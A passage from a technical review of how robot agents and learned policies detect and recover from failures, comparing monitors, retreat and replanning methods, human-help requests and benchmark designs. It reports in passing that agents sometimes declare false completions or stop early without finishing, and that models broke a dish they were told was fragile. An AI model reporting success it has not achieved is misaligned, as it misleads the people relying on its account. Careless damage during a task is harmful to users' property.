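On RoboCasa365, a set of simulated kitchen tasks, Auriga succeeded in 73.2% of 250 runs, compared with 59.2% for the best earlier agent using the same model. StellarEdge AI had improved Auriga by studying failures on RoboDojo, so RoboCasa365 is a useful second test. But the simulator gave the agent live values of the conditions that decided success. In one run, the stove's knob looked off, but the agent could read from these values that the burner was still on. The result is therefore little evidence of how well Auriga would notice a false completion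 without those values.

Of its 67 failures there, 23 ran out of model requests and 44 ended after the model took no action for several turns. Auriga's checks begin with an action, so catching a model that does nothing would still require a separate stall detector.

All these tests took place in simulation, which paused during each model call. RoboDojo runs averaged 18.8 minutes and 47.5 model calls. In a real kitchen, someone could take the milk while the robot was still planning its grasp.

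### Resuming as if nothing had changed

A recovery can also go wrong after it seems to have worked. Suppose the robot misses the carton, pulls back its arm and opens its gripper. The robot looks much as it did before the attempt, but its fingers may have pushed the carton behind the juice. If the planner resumes the old plan as though nothing had moved, the robot will reach for the wrong place.

In *Lost in Recovery*, Bang, Park and colleagues (2026) studied recovery in agents that operate a computer with mouse and keyboard, not in robots. They took successful runs, led the agent off course partway through, and tested whether it could return to the state it had left. A return counted only if the screen matched and replaying the rest of the recorded actions still completed the task. The replay was necessary because a hidden setting can change without altering the screen.

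Agents that just carried on with the task rarely returned to the earlier state. Explicitly telling them to return raised the success rate by about 18 points on average, but even the best agents often failed. Some then acted on the state they expected instead of the one they had reached. One agent, for example, scrolled down to find a font in a menu although a terminal window was covering the screen.

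Returning imperfectly may be worse than not returning at all. With recovery added, task success fell from 54.9% to 51.6% for EvoCUA-32B and from 17.3% to 15.7% for UI-TARS-1.5-7B, which were both poor at returning. It rose from 70.3% to 71.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 38.8% to 41.6% for Qwen3.5-9B. This is weak evidence of harm, because each figure averages only two runs and the changes are mostly smaller than the variation between runs.

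The risk is probably greater for robots, because a kitchen has no undo button. To avoid it, a builder can have the program discard every fact that a failed action might have changed. If K is the robot's record, C(a) the set of facts that action a could have altered even by failing, and O what the robot now observes, the new record is

K′ = (K \ C(a)) ∪ O.

For a missed grasp, C(a), the set of facts the action may have changed, includes "milk on top shelf", "milk upright" and "gripper empty". The robot has to confirm these with new pictures or sensor readings before it uses them as preconditions. It can keep "table is in the dining room", which a missed grasp can't change. The robot may keep relying on false facts if C(a) is too small, but making it too large wastes time on unnecessary checks.

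### Asking a person

Asking a person for help can end a loop or a stall that the robot has no skill to escape, because the person can see that the carton is behind the juice, or reach it when the robot can't. But asking can prevent a false completion only if the robot doubts that it succeeded. *Real-Time Service Robot Replanning via Simple Button Interaction for Improved Task Success* (2026) says more generally that a robot can't ask for help if it doesn't recognise that it has failed.

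That paper also describes KnowNo, which has a rule for when the robot should ask for help before anything goes wrong. The planner generates several possible actions, and a statistical procedure narrows them to a set that contains the right one with a chosen level of confidence. The robot acts if only one action remains and asks if there are several. This would be useful if the fridge held two cartons and the robot didn't know which one its user wanted, but it wouldn't detect a missed grasp.

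After a failure, the builder has to weigh another attempt against an interruption. Let c be the cost of an attempt, q its chance of success, r the chance that it causes damage costing D, and h the cost of asking. If the person can always solve the problem, another attempt is worthwhile when

c + rD < qh.

Suppose an attempt takes half a minute, asking for help is as bad as a ten-minute delay, and each attempt has a 2% chance of causing a spill that would take an hour to clean up. Including cleanup, an attempt then takes 0.5 + 1.2 = 1.7 minutes on average. Success avoids the equivalent of a ten-minute delay, so the robot should try again if its chance of success is above 17% and ask for help if it is lower.

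*On-Demand Human Assistance for Task Continuation under Physical Action Failures* (Hasegawa, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) tested requests for human help with two real robots. One had an arm and picked up rubbish, and the other carried it to a collection point. OpenAI's o3 chose the actions. When a robot failed to detect, pick up or place an object, o3 could try again or call a skill named "help", which sent a person a description of the problem.

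The planner then paused while the person did the job by steering the robot remotely. Afterwards, the person described in ordinary language what had changed, for example that the towel was now on top of the other robot. The planner added this to its information about the situation and used it to choose the next action. Without the report, it might have sent the robot back for a towel that was no longer there.

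Twelve participants had 25 minutes per condition and six pieces of rubbish to collect. The robots collected an average of 1.6 pieces when they could request help, 2.7 when the participants steered throughout, and none in any run without help. Without help, they typically got into loops. In some runs, the robot dropped an object without detecting the drop and kept searching for it. A request for help can solve this even if the robot has misidentified the cause, because the robot only has to detect that the search has failed, and the person can see the object on the floor.

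One weakness of the comparison is that all participants steered the robots themselves first, so they had already practised before using the version with help. Hasegawa and colleagues also didn't test physical help without the verbal report, so the experiment doesn't show how much the report added. The difference between help on request and full remote control wasn't statistically significant, but with only twelve participants, that doesn't show that they are equally good. For objects that were hard to pick up or detect, the averages were 0.66 and 1.5.

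People made mistakes too. Some typed instructions when they needed to steer the robot, and in one case the two robots collided after a person had put the rubbish in the box. The planner should therefore check a person's report as it would check its own actions. If someone steers the arm, puts the milk on the table and reports only "the milk is on the table", the robot still has to check whether its gripper is empty and whether the fridge door is closed.

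## Recovery when a learned policy moves the robot

A language-model planner can respond to a failed grasp by adding a step to its plan, but a learned policy has no plan to change, and the demonstrations it was trained on seldom show how to recover from a miss.

### How often policies recover unaided

Yu and Qiu (2026), in *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101*, counted recoveries on a cheap tabletop arm with imprecise motors. They tested three VLAs (π0.5, Wall-X and SmolVLA) and ACT, an imitation-trained policy without language pretraining. Each policy learned from 100 demonstrations per task and then attempted each of four tasks 20 times: moving a pen, sorting out a pink block, packing snacks into a box and putting a pen into a holder. They counted a recovery when the policy returned to a workable state after a failure and continued without help.

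| Policy | Successful trials (of 80) | Recoveries | Recovery rate | Failed trials with a repetition loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 45 | 8 of 26 | 30.77% | 32 of 35 |
| Wall-X | 41 | 8 of 39 | 20.51% | 39 of 39 |
| ACT | 27 | 2 of 31 | 6.45% | 49 of 53 |
| SmolVLA | 26 | 1 of 31 | 3.23% | 51 of 54 |

π0.5 and Wall-X both recovered eight times. The 95% intervals for their rates run from about 17% to 50% and from about 11% to 36%, so the order of the two is uncertain. Recovery also depended on the task. Packing snacks accounted for 11 of the 19 recoveries, while the block task had 39 opportunities and only one recovery.

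Even these low rates may be too high, because Yu and Qiu define an opportunity as any failure event but count only 31 opportunities for ACT, which failed 53 trials.

Repetition loops appeared in 171 of the 181 failed trials, or 94%. The label covers any repeated, oscillating or redundant movement without progress. Most of these trials also had an unstable grasp. The policies differed more in how often they continued as though a failed action had worked, for example by moving an empty gripper to the target. ACT did this in 98% of its failed trials and π0.5 in 46%.

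Extra time doesn't help much. *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack* (Landeg and Tambe, 2026) doubled the step limit for three vision-language-action models (VLAs) on LIBERO-Long, a set of ten simulated multi-step tasks. Success rates rose by only 2.3 to 3.7 percentage points.

Retraining a policy on only a few recoveries can make it worse. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Back to the Familiar Future*, retrained a VLA in three ways on a limited set of recovery attempts. Its success on ordinary tasks fell from 93.2% to between 66% and 79%, and it got worse at recovering. This is one reason to keep the policy frozen and add a recovery mechanism around it.

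### How a monitor detects trouble

A recovery mechanism needs a signal for when to intervene. One signal is disagreement between actions sampled from the same policy. Because many VLAs start from random noise, they can produce two different chunks from the same image. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *RESETTLE*, measure the difference as

d = Σ wₕ · Δ(aₕ, aₕ′),

where aₕ and aₕ′ are the movements at step h of the two chunks, Δ is the distance between them, and the weights wₕ add up to 1. If one chunk moves the gripper 2 cm to the left at every step and the other moves it 2 cm to the right, d is 4 cm. If both reach for the carton along nearly the same path, d is close to zero.

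RESETTLE sets its threshold at the 95th percentile of d on the training data and triggers a recovery only if d exceeds that threshold at two decisions in a row. The second sample added no measurable computing time.

Another signal is a lack of progress. A monitor by Shin and colleagues checks the robot's own readings for signs such as an arm that hardly moves despite continuing commands, repeated changes of direction, or a gripper width outside the range seen in successful runs. Any enabled signal can trigger recovery. Because the monitor doesn't use the camera, it can't detect that the carton has moved until the arm behaves unusually.

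A small classifier can also detect failures from the policy's internal features, the numbers the policy computes while processing an image. Landeg and Tambe describe SAFE, a 2025 detector that works this way and carries over to new tasks and policies, but only detects failures. Their own system, Backtrack, adds a similar classifier that estimates the probability that a run will fail. They trained it on thousands of runs of the frozen policy and labelled every image with the final outcome of its run, so nobody had to mark where a failure began.

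In a test on 2,772 further runs, of which 135 failed, the classifier for π0.5 flagged 80% of the failures and 2.0% of the successes at a threshold of 0.99, or about 108 true alarms and 53 false ones. At a threshold of 0.9, it flagged 96% of the failures and 6.1% of the successes, or about 130 true alarms and 161 false ones. Because this policy seldom fails, even a low false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than true ones.

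A vision-language model can also act as a judge. It can name the problem, such as a carton lying on its side, but each check takes time. Chen and colleagues measured 107 milliseconds per check with a fairly small model. They point out that frequent checks use more computation, infrequent ones delay the correction, and checks that run in the background may use an outdated image.

### When a policy is consistently wrong

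Low disagreement suggests that the policy's choices are stable, but they can still be wrong. If the robot mistakes the orange juice for the milk, both sampled chunks may reach for the juice. The difference d then stays near zero, and the monitor detects nothing. For policies that control the gripper's position directly, RESETTLE also leaves rotation and gripper commands out of d, so two chunks that follow the same path would count as agreeing even if one closed the gripper and the other left it open.

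Chen and colleagues report how often the trigger condition occurred in failed and successful runs. The ranges below cover seven kinds of disturbance, such as a moved camera or a reworded instruction.

| Policy and simulated test | Failed runs that never triggered recovery | Successful runs that did |
|---|---|---|
| QwenPI, LIBERO-Plus | 0–22% | 9–43% |
| FastWAM, LIBERO-Plus | 25–58% | 8–13% |
| LDA, RoboCasa Tabletop | 53% | 30% |
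| SmolVLA, Meta-World | 76% | 8% |

The monitor missed about three quarters of SmolVLA's failures. Chen and colleagues explain that a policy can propose consistent actions while misjudging a position or misunderstanding the instruction. The monitor missed the largest share of QwenPI's failures when the instruction had changed, which fits this explanation. For FastWAM, the share was largest when the camera had moved, so misunderstood instructions can't explain all the misses.

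The rates for QwenPI are rough at best. Based on them, about half of all runs under image noise should trigger a recovery, but RESETTLE took over in only 8% of those runs when it was active. The two figures should be close, because the first trigger comes before RESETTLE has corrected anything.

A disagreement check can raise false alarms in successful runs because disagreement is sometimes harmless, as when one chunk of actions passes a jar on the left and the other passes it on the right. It can also miss a policy that confidently reaches for the juice by mistake, which a builder needs a visual check of the target to catch.

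### Retracing the arm's path

Backtrack's recovery is the simplest of the four for frozen policies. While the policy runs, a program records the arm's movements. When the predicted probability of failure exceeds a threshold, the program pauses the policy, plays the recorded movements in reverse and lets the policy try again. It records the actual movements rather than the commands because something may block the arm. If the policy commands a 5 cm move but a shelf stops the arm after 1 cm, reversing the command would move the arm too far back.

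Suppose the robot has closed its gripper beside the carton and started to lift. Backtrack lowers the arm, reopens the gripper and withdraws it along the path it took in. The BEHAVIOR Challenge winners' policy lacked this reopening step.

With π0.5, the arm retreated a fixed 50 steps. With SmolVLA, it retreated at least 50 steps, then continued until the predicted probability of failure fell below 0.2 or it reached 150 steps. The trigger stayed off for 50 steps after each retreat, and runs in the main tests were limited to three retreats.

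Landeg and Tambe tested this in simulation, with 2,500 runs per policy on LIBERO-Long. The policies had double the usual step limit both with and without Backtrack, so the gains don't come from extra time.

| Policy | Success alone | Success with Backtrack | Reduction in failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 61.0% | 68.4% | 19% |
| π0-FAST | 85.3% | 92.4% | 48% |
| π0.5 | 94.7% | 96.3% | 30% |

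They chose the settings based partly on these same runs. On the runs not used for that choice, the gains for SmolVLA and π0-FAST were about as large, but π0.5 gained only 0.7 points, compared with 1.6 overall. The gains were also smaller on three sets of shorter tasks, where success fell slightly in three of the nine comparisons.

A simple formula explains why. If S and F are the shares of runs that succeed and fail without help, c is the share of failures that the mechanism rescues and b the share of successes that it spoils, then success changes by

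cF − bS.

If c is 25% and b is 3%, success would rise by about 7.9 points for SmolVLA on LIBERO-Long, where F is 39%, but fall by about 2.8 points for π0.5 on LIBERO-Object, where F is 0.8%.

The interruptions seem to spoil few runs on long tasks. Backtrack interrupted 33.7% of π0-FAST's runs on LIBERO-Long, although the policy fails only 14.7% of runs without it. More than half of the interrupted runs would probably have succeeded anyway, yet overall success rose by 7.1 points. Poorly chosen settings can lower the success rate. With a threshold of 0.90 and the adaptive retreat, π0.5's rate was 1.9 points lower than without Backtrack.

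It isn't clear why a second attempt works when the policy hasn't changed. If nothing differed between attempts, the robot would repeat the miss. The arm returns only approximately to its earlier position, the objects may have moved, and the policy may sample different movements. Landeg and Tambe didn't separate these causes.

### Moving towards a demonstrated position

Backtrack returns the arm to where it has been in the current run. RESETTLE moves it towards a position from a successful demonstration of the same task:

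1. When the sampled chunks have disagreed at two decisions in a row, the system discards the movements still waiting to run.
2. An image encoder compares the current camera image with images from the demonstrations and finds the closest match.
3. The system computes a movement from the robot's current position towards its position in that demonstration.
4. A small network adjusts the movement to allow for differences between the two scenes. In the LIBERO tests, the system drops the adjustment if it is more than half as large as the original movement or points in too different a direction.
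5. The robot carries out one step of the corrected movement, and the policy takes over again with a new image.

If the arm is approaching the carton at a bad angle, the closest demonstration may show the gripper squarely in front of the carton. One step won't move the arm all the way to that position, but the system can intervene again. On LIBERO-Plus, it intervened in 27% of QwenPI's runs, an average of 18 times in each of those runs.

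LIBERO-Plus has 10,030 simulated cases with changes to the camera, lighting, instruction and other conditions. On these cases, RESETTLE raised success from 49.3% to 58.0% for FastWAM, from 70.0% to 73.7% for π0.5 and from 80.2% to 84.6% for QwenPI. Most of the gain came from moving the robot towards the demonstrated position. Without the network's adjustment, the three policies still reached 55.9%, 72.9% and 83.1%.

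RESETTLE helped most when the arm started in an unusual position. QwenPI's success rose by 21.4 points in those cases, which also accounted for 79% of all corrections. Under each of the other six disturbances, its success changed by between −0.2 and +4.2 points. RESETTLE is therefore good at bringing an arm back to familiar positions, but these results are weaker evidence that it can repair the consequences of a mistake. In one recorded run, though, a bowl slipped from the gripper, and after a correction the policy picked it up again and continued towards the plate.

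Chen and colleagues also tested RESETTLE on a real arm, with 20 trials of each of four tasks. QwenPI's average score rose from 66.7% to 78.8%, and that of VLAct, another VLA, rose from 86.3% to 92.9%. In the task of picking up a cube, QwenPI's successes rose from 11 to 14. RESETTLE can also work under a planner. When GPT-5.5 chose the steps and π0.5 moved the simulated arm, adding it raised successes from 42 to 50 in 100 trials.

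### Aiming for an image from before the mistake

Some VLAs predict an image of the near future and then choose movements that lead towards it. After a mistake, the current image is unfamiliar, so the predicted image and the movements based on it may be poor. B2FF, a method from Shin and colleagues, avoids this by having the policy generate its predicted images before it starts. The method changes only the policy's input.

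For the milk task, the policy would start from an image of the closed fridge and generate an image of the next milestone, perhaps the open door. From that image it would generate one of the gripper at the carton, then one of the carton in the gripper, and so on for 12 images. The robot doesn't move during this stage.

If something goes wrong at milestone f, the system considers up to five of the stored images: f − 1 (going back), f (trying again), and f + 1, f + 2 and f + 4 (skipping ahead). A selector scores each image, and the policy then chooses movements that lead from the real scene towards the highest-scoring one. To train the selector, the researchers restarted simulated failures from the same point with each candidate image and recorded which attempts succeeded.

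Researchers tested B2FF on 480 simulated LIBERO episodes. In each, they shifted the gripper, moved the object or laid it on its side, usually around the time of the grasp. UD-VLA, the policy without the recovery method, succeeded in 56.3% of episodes. Adding B2FF raised success to 74.0% when the researchers gave the system the time of the disturbance. The gain was less than half as large with the system's own monitor, which brought success to 64.4%. The gap was wider on long tasks, where success rose from 55.8% to 87.5% with the known time and to 63.3% with the monitor.

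The same applies to the tests without added disturbances. B2FF raised success from 91.3% to 93.7% when a person marked the moment each run first went visibly wrong, and to 92.0% when it used its own monitor.

Using imagined images as goals gave 74.0% on the disturbed episodes, compared with 62.3% for real images from earlier in the run, both with the known time. Unlike a real past image, which can only lead the robot back, an imagined one can show a later stage.

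On a real robot, B2FF succeeded in 61.1% of 90 trials with a shifted gripper or object. The selector trained only in simulation succeeded in 55.6%, or five fewer trials.

### Comparing futures before acting

At regular points in the run, *ForkCast* (Wen, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compares up to three options: continue with the policy's action chunk, move the camera and get a new chunk from the policy, or use a conventional motion planner to reach and grasp the object. It does not use a separate failure monitor.

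To compare them, a world model (a network that predicts the consequences of actions) forecasts what the head camera would see after 64 steps of each option. It predicts a compressed representation and not an actual picture. A second network then estimates the task's progress from each forecast. The researchers trained it on runs in which they had tried every available option from the same starting point. Progress in most tasks was

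ρ = 1 − D/D_ref, limited to values between 0 and 1,

where D is the object's distance from its goal and D_ref is a reference distance shared by all the options. The robot carries out the option with the highest estimate and continues as normal if there is a tie.

Suppose the estimates for the milk robot are 0.1 for continuing, 0.2 for a new view and 0.5 for a new grasp. The planner chooses the new grasp because it has the highest estimate. It moves the gripper to the carton, closes the gripper and hands control back to the policy. If a jar hid the carton, the new view might score highest.

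The simulated test had five tasks, such as placing a cup and stacking blocks. In some runs a thin pillar blocked the camera's view of the object, and in others the object slipped 4 cm. The table gives successes in 30 runs, calculated from the published percentages. The last row is a reference that tries every option and picks the one that turned out best, which a real robot can't do.

| Method | No disturbance | Object slipped | View blocked |
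|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 alone | 16 | 3 | 5 |
| New view on a fixed schedule | 11 | 3 | 7 |
| New grasp on a fixed schedule | 21 | 10 | 3 |
| ForkCast | 23 | 10 | 8 |
| Best option, known from the outcome | 25 | 11 | 8 |

Across the two disturbances, ForkCast raised success from 8 of 60 runs (13.3%) to 18 of 60 (30.0%). The 95% intervals are wide, at 7% to 24% and 20% to 43%. After a slip, ForkCast did no better than grasping again on a fixed schedule, but it handles both disturbances, whereas each fixed schedule helps with only one.

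The last row suggests that better predictions would add little here. Even with perfect knowledge of the outcomes over 64 steps, the robot would have succeeded in only 19 of the 60 disturbed runs, so the main limit is the small number of repairs it can choose from.

Another weakness is that the progress measure can't distinguish between options until the object moves. While the robot is reaching for the carton, the carton stays the same distance from the table whatever the robot does. In 14 of the 30 decisions that Wen and colleagues examined, all options made equal progress, mostly because the object hadn't moved yet. In the other 16, ForkCast picked the best option 12 times, compared with 6 for a random choice.

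The system worked with two other policies without retraining. On a real two-armed robot it improved success in all four settings tested, but it first needed 360 recorded attempts on that robot.

### Building new recovery behaviours

All four of these systems rely on a skill that the policy or a conventional program already has. *Recova* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) aims to add missing skills. A code-writing language model first uses recordings of the robot's workstation to build a simulated copy, or digital twin. It attempts the task there, diagnoses its failures and develops a correction for each, such as "push the stuck ring down". Successful runs serve as training data for a task policy, and successful corrections for a separate recovery policy.

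On the real robot, a vision-language model monitors the task policy. If the scene has been disturbed and the recovery policy includes a suitable correction, the robot attempts it. The monitor then checks that the scene is workable, and the robot returns to its home position and tries the task again. If no correction is available or the correction fails, a person demonstrates one by controlling the robot.

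In Recova, Liu and colleagues retrain both policies after each round of data collection, using an adapted form of DAgger. They train the task policy on successful runs and human demonstrations of the task, and the recovery policy on verified corrections and human demonstrations of recovery.

The real-robot tests covered four tasks, with 20 trials each: packing a pencil box, stacking rings, drawing a mahjong tile, and discarding one. The original task policy succeeded in 19 of 80 trials (23.8%). Retraining it raised this to 62 (77.5%), and adding recovery skills raised it to 70 (87.5%). Retraining therefore accounts for 43 of the 51 additional successes, and the recovery skills for 8.

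The robots also needed less human help. While they were learning to draw a mahjong tile, a person took over in 7 of 8 episodes in the first round and in none of 7 in the fourth, though this is a small sample from one task. In a later session with four robots, people still controlled the robots for 11% of the total time.

Recova also had the highest average success rate on two simulated benchmarks. It scored 78.8% on LIBERO-Pro, against 71.7% for the strongest earlier system, and 64.9% on MolmoSpaces, against 38.0%. In those tests, written recovery programs took over when the policy had stalled or run out of time. A run counted as a success even if the program finished the task itself, so the gains don't show that the policy could continue after a repair.

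### Requirements, delays and errors that remain

A builder can't rank the five systems by success rate, because their policies, tasks and disturbances differ. It is easier to compare what each system requires.

| System | What it needs | Delay | What it can't repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backtrack | Access to the policy's internal features; about 8,000 to 20,000 runs labelled as successes or failures | Very little for detection; usually 50 to 150 steps per retreat | Moved objects, or tasks that need a new approach |
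| RESETTLE | A policy that samples its actions; successful demonstrations; a trained image encoder | 84 ms of computation per correction, after disagreement at two decisions | Consistent errors that never trigger it; some physical obstructions |
| B2FF | A VLA that predicts images; a selector trained on recovery attempts | Imagining 12 images before the start; one selection per recovery | Wrong, hidden or unreachable objects; skills the policy lacks |
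| ForkCast | A movable camera, an object detector, a motion planner and a trained world model | 1.4 s of computation per decision, plus finding the options and moving the camera | Anything that a new view or a new grasp can't solve |
| Recova | A digital twin, a vision-language monitor, people to give demonstrations, and retraining | The correction, a check and a new attempt from the home position | Failures without a learned skill, until a person demonstrates one |

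Backtrack and RESETTLE add delay mainly when they intervene, while ForkCast looks around before every decision, even if it then lets the policy continue. On the real robot, turning the camera took less than a second, but raising it took about five seconds, which is too slow when a carton is tipping over.

Whether any of the five methods can recover from a dropped carton depends on where it lands. If the carton is still upright on the shelf, a few centimetres from where it was, all five might lead to another grasp. Backtrack leaves the carton where it fell and relies on the policy to find it, while ForkCast's planner locates it with the camera.

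A carton lying on its side is harder. ForkCast's new grasp keeps the gripper's current orientation, which may not suit a carton in that position. B2FF handled objects laid on their sides in 67.5% of 40 simulated episodes, but it was again given the time of the disturbance. Recova's robot learned to stand a fallen mahjong tile upright, and a similar skill might work for a carton.

If the carton is on the floor, beyond the arm's reach, none of these methods can retrieve it. If it has burst, retracing the arm's path could spread the milk. Landeg and Tambe warn that the arm may push objects further as it retreats. A monitor that only predicts failure can't distinguish a burst carton from a clean miss, so the robot must observe the scene again before it moves back.

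## Testing whether a recovery mechanism works

If a robot fetches the milk more often after a builder adds a recovery mechanism, the improvement may come from extra time, easier scenes or chance. To rule these out, the builder has to run the same scenes with and without the mechanism, both when something goes wrong and when nothing does.

### Four sets of runs

In a simulator, the builder can make the carton slip out of the gripper during the first grasp and land upright on the same shelf. Each saved starting scene then gets four runs:

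| | Recovery off | Recovery on |
|---|---|---|
| Carton slips | How often the robot recovers unaided | How often it recovers with help |
| No injected failure | How often it normally succeeds | How often it succeeds despite false alarms |

These runs measure an average effect over many scenes, whereas replaying a single failed run helps to find the cause of that failure. If both runs in a table row also use the same random numbers, they stay identical until the mechanism first intervenes. A builder usually can't control the random numbers of a commercial language model, so a planner that uses one needs several runs per scene.

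Suppose the builder runs 100 scenes in which the carton slips, each once with recovery and once without. The robot succeeds both times in 40 scenes, fails both times in 35, succeeds only with recovery in 20, and succeeds only without it in 5. Recovery raises success from 45% to 60%, a gain of 15 points with a 95% interval from about 6 to 24. If each version were tested on 100 separate scenes, the same success rates would give an interval from about 1 to 29. Pairing also reveals the five runs that the mechanism spoiled.

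The robot needs the same budget with and without recovery, for example 400 steps, and every step spent retreating or looking around counts toward it. A limit on model calls can give a different result from a limit on minutes. In *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, Laurente-Ticong describes a test by Robocurve in which OpenAI's Astra stood three bottles upright with real robot arms. With the same allowance of model calls, new control software raised successes from 5 to 10 out of 10 and cut the median time from 16.6 to 4 minutes. Under a ten-minute limit, the old software might have done even worse.

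In the runs without an injected failure, the builder records how often the mechanism intervenes and how those runs end. Someone has to check each alarm, because the robot can miss the carton even when no failure was injected, in which case the alarm is correct.

The builder should score the final position of the milk, the robot's report and any damage separately. The W and B scores cover the first two but not damage, so a robot that knocks over a glass before delivering the milk on its fourth attempt would count as a full success. Each extra attempt by a recovery mechanism is another chance to break something, and damage is common enough to matter. Laurente-Ticong reports that the company Artificial Analysis gave nine language models control of a simulated humanoid robot. In a separate experiment, it gave them a breakable dish, and seven of the nine broke it at least once, although the researchers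 had told them it was fragile.

### Injecting six kinds of failure

Wei, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Systematic Study of Embodied System 2 over Full Task Execution*, injected failures into simulated household tasks. "System 2" is their name for the model that chooses the skills. A conventional program, "System 1", carries them out, and it is the same for every model, so differences in grasping ability don't affect the comparison. This program produces six kinds of failure on purpose:

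| Injected failure | What happens | What the robot has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp slip | The object drops to a nearby spot within reach | Find it, approach it and pick it up again |
| Dropped placement | The object lands beside its destination | Pick it up and place it again |
| Partial opening | The door doesn't open far enough | Look, then open it fully |
| Partial closing | The door stays partly open | Look, then close it fully |
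| Wrong-target navigation | The robot drives to a different object | Recognise the mistake and drive to the right one |
| Incomplete navigation | The robot stops short of its target | Check its position and drive on |

A rule for each failure specifies the skill and object involved, the conditions that trigger it, the change to the scene and the maximum number of times it can happen. For the milk robot, the rule might make the carton fall only the first time the robot picks it up. The maximum matters because repeating the same action will often fix a failure that happens once but not one that happens every time.

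After each skill, the model receives pictures and a message that the call has finished, but it isn't told whether the skill worked. Wei and colleagues also record whether the planned failure took place, because the robot can't drop the carton if it never reaches for it. Before testing any models, they checked that a program with full knowledge of the scene could still complete each task after the failure, so that an impossible task wouldn't be mistaken for a failed recovery.

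The main results combine 13 kinds of task into one failure-recovery group, so they don't show how much each of the six failures in the table lowered success. Only six of the 13 kinds involve those failures. In four others, something is already wrong at the start, such as a running tap. In the remaining three, the scene changes during the run, for example when a container closes again. The group had 130 tasks in each of the two simulators, BEHAVIOR and ProcTHOR. A task counted as a success only if the scene met the goal and the model had given the command to stop.

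| System | Success in BEHAVIOR | Success in ProcTHOR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 76.2% | 43.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 50.8% | 27.7% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 20.8% | 26.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B with harness | 65.4% | 39.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 15.4% | 8.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B with harness | 50.8% | 30.0% |
| Embodied-R1.5 | 16.9% | 7.7% |
| Molmo2-ER-4B | 13.1% | 0.8% |
| RoboBrain2.5-8B | 10.8% | 9.2% |
| RynnBrain 1.1 9B | 6.9% | 2.3% |

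The last four models were trained specifically for robots, and this gave them no consistent advantage.

Comparing recovery tasks with routine ones can't supply the missing figures either, because the two groups contain different tasks. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in only 42.0% of the routine tasks in BEHAVIOR, compared with 76.2% on failure recovery, though failures presumably don't make tasks easier. The routine group includes long jobs such as washing, heating and storing a potato, while one of the recovery tasks is simply to close a cabinet whose door stops partway. To measure how much a partly closed door lowers the success rate, a builder would have to run the same task with and without the injected failure.

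Wei and colleagues ran a matched test of recovery. Their harness records what the robot has seen, limits repeated exploration and checks actions. After each movement or manipulation, the same model compares pictures from before and after and decides whether the action succeeded, failed or had an unclear result. After a failure, the robot looks again, makes a new approach or retries the action. The table shows how many tasks Qwen3.8-27B completed with the whole harness, and how many it completed when only the checks and recovery were switched off. The counts are calculated from the published percentages.

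| Task group | BEHAVIOR, off | BEHAVIOR, on | ProcTHOR, off | ProcTHOR, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure recovery | 28 of 130 | 85 of 130 | 36 of 130 | 51 of 130 |
| Routine | 38 of 100 | 36 of 100 | 45 of 130 | 43 of 130 |
| Dependent on observation | 31 of 90 | 31 of 90 | 38 of 90 | 34 of 90 |
| Combined tasks | 29 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 18 of 100 | 17 of 100 |
| All | 126 of 420 | 182 of 420 | 137 of 450 | 145 of 450 |

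In BEHAVIOR, recovery tripled the number of completed failure tasks, with almost no losses in the other groups. In ProcTHOR, it rescued 15 failure tasks, but 7 fewer tasks were completed in the other groups. Losses this small could be chance. Both versions had the same limit on skill calls, between 24 and 48 depending on the task, but the checks needed extra model calls that didn't count towards the limit and would take time on a real robot.

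Across the six open models, 47.7% of 4,813 failed runs ended because the model stopped too early. These stops resemble false completions, because the prompt told the model to stop only once the whole task was done. In 40.2% of the failed runs, the model made at least three identical calls in a row.

As a control, Wei and colleagues also replaced every picture with a black image, since a robot that can't see shouldn't be able to detect a failure. Without the harness, Qwen3.8-27B still completed 10 of the 130 failure tasks in BEHAVIOR, compared with 27 when it could see. Some apparent recoveries may therefore come from luck or from a habit of repeating commands.

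To check whether the harness also helps with real images, Wei and colleagues showed the models recordings of real robots and asked for the next skill call. When the robot needed to recover from a failure, Qwen3.8-27B gave the right call in 23.3% of cases without the harness and 51.7% with it. However, some of these "failures" were ordinary actions that the researchers had cut off midway, and no robot carried out the model's answers.

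### Failures from the robots' own runs

Injected failures can be tidier than real ones. A real miss may leave a carton wedged behind the juice and the robot's wrist twisted against the shelf, which a builder might not think to simulate. In *LIBERO-Recover*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore collected failures that robot policies had produced themselves.

They ran six policies on 130 simulated LIBERO tasks without disturbing the scenes. A vision-language model marked when each run first went wrong and rated how hard the damage would be to repair, and people reviewed its ratings. The researchers then took the positions of the robot and the objects from the simulator's records. They also trained policies on human demonstrations of recovery and collected the failures that those policies still made. The result was 2,178 failed scenes at four levels:

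- At level 1, repeating the action is enough.
- At level 2, the object has moved or turned, so the robot has to reach for it differently.
- At level 3, the robot first has to repair the state of an object, for example by standing a carton upright.
- At level 4, another object is in the way and the robot has to move it first.

For each attempt, the simulator loads a failed scene and shifts the loose objects by up to 2 cm. The gripper starts open in half of the attempts and fully closed in the rest. The policy then has 520 steps, or 26 seconds, to finish the original task. The table gives each policy's average over four equally weighted sets of tasks, calculated from the published results.

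| Policy | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 48.4% | 26.4% | 14.2% | 5.1% |
| π0 | 46.8% | 23.9% | 13.6% | 4.3% |
| π0-FAST | 40.0% | 22.9% | 16.0% | 3.9% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 30.4% | 25.6% | 15.3% | 1.3% |
| Wan2-Policy | 17.8% | 16.3% | 12.5% | 3.8% |
| Cosmos-Predict2-Policy | 15.2% | 14.8% | 9.9% | 0.0% |

Even the best policies failed more than half the time when a plain retry would have been enough, and almost none could clear an obstacle. The order of the top two, OpenVLA-OFT and π0, means little because the data may contain a copying error. Their results are identical in 7 of the 16 underlying figures, including all four for the largest set of tasks, which is very unlikely for two different policies.

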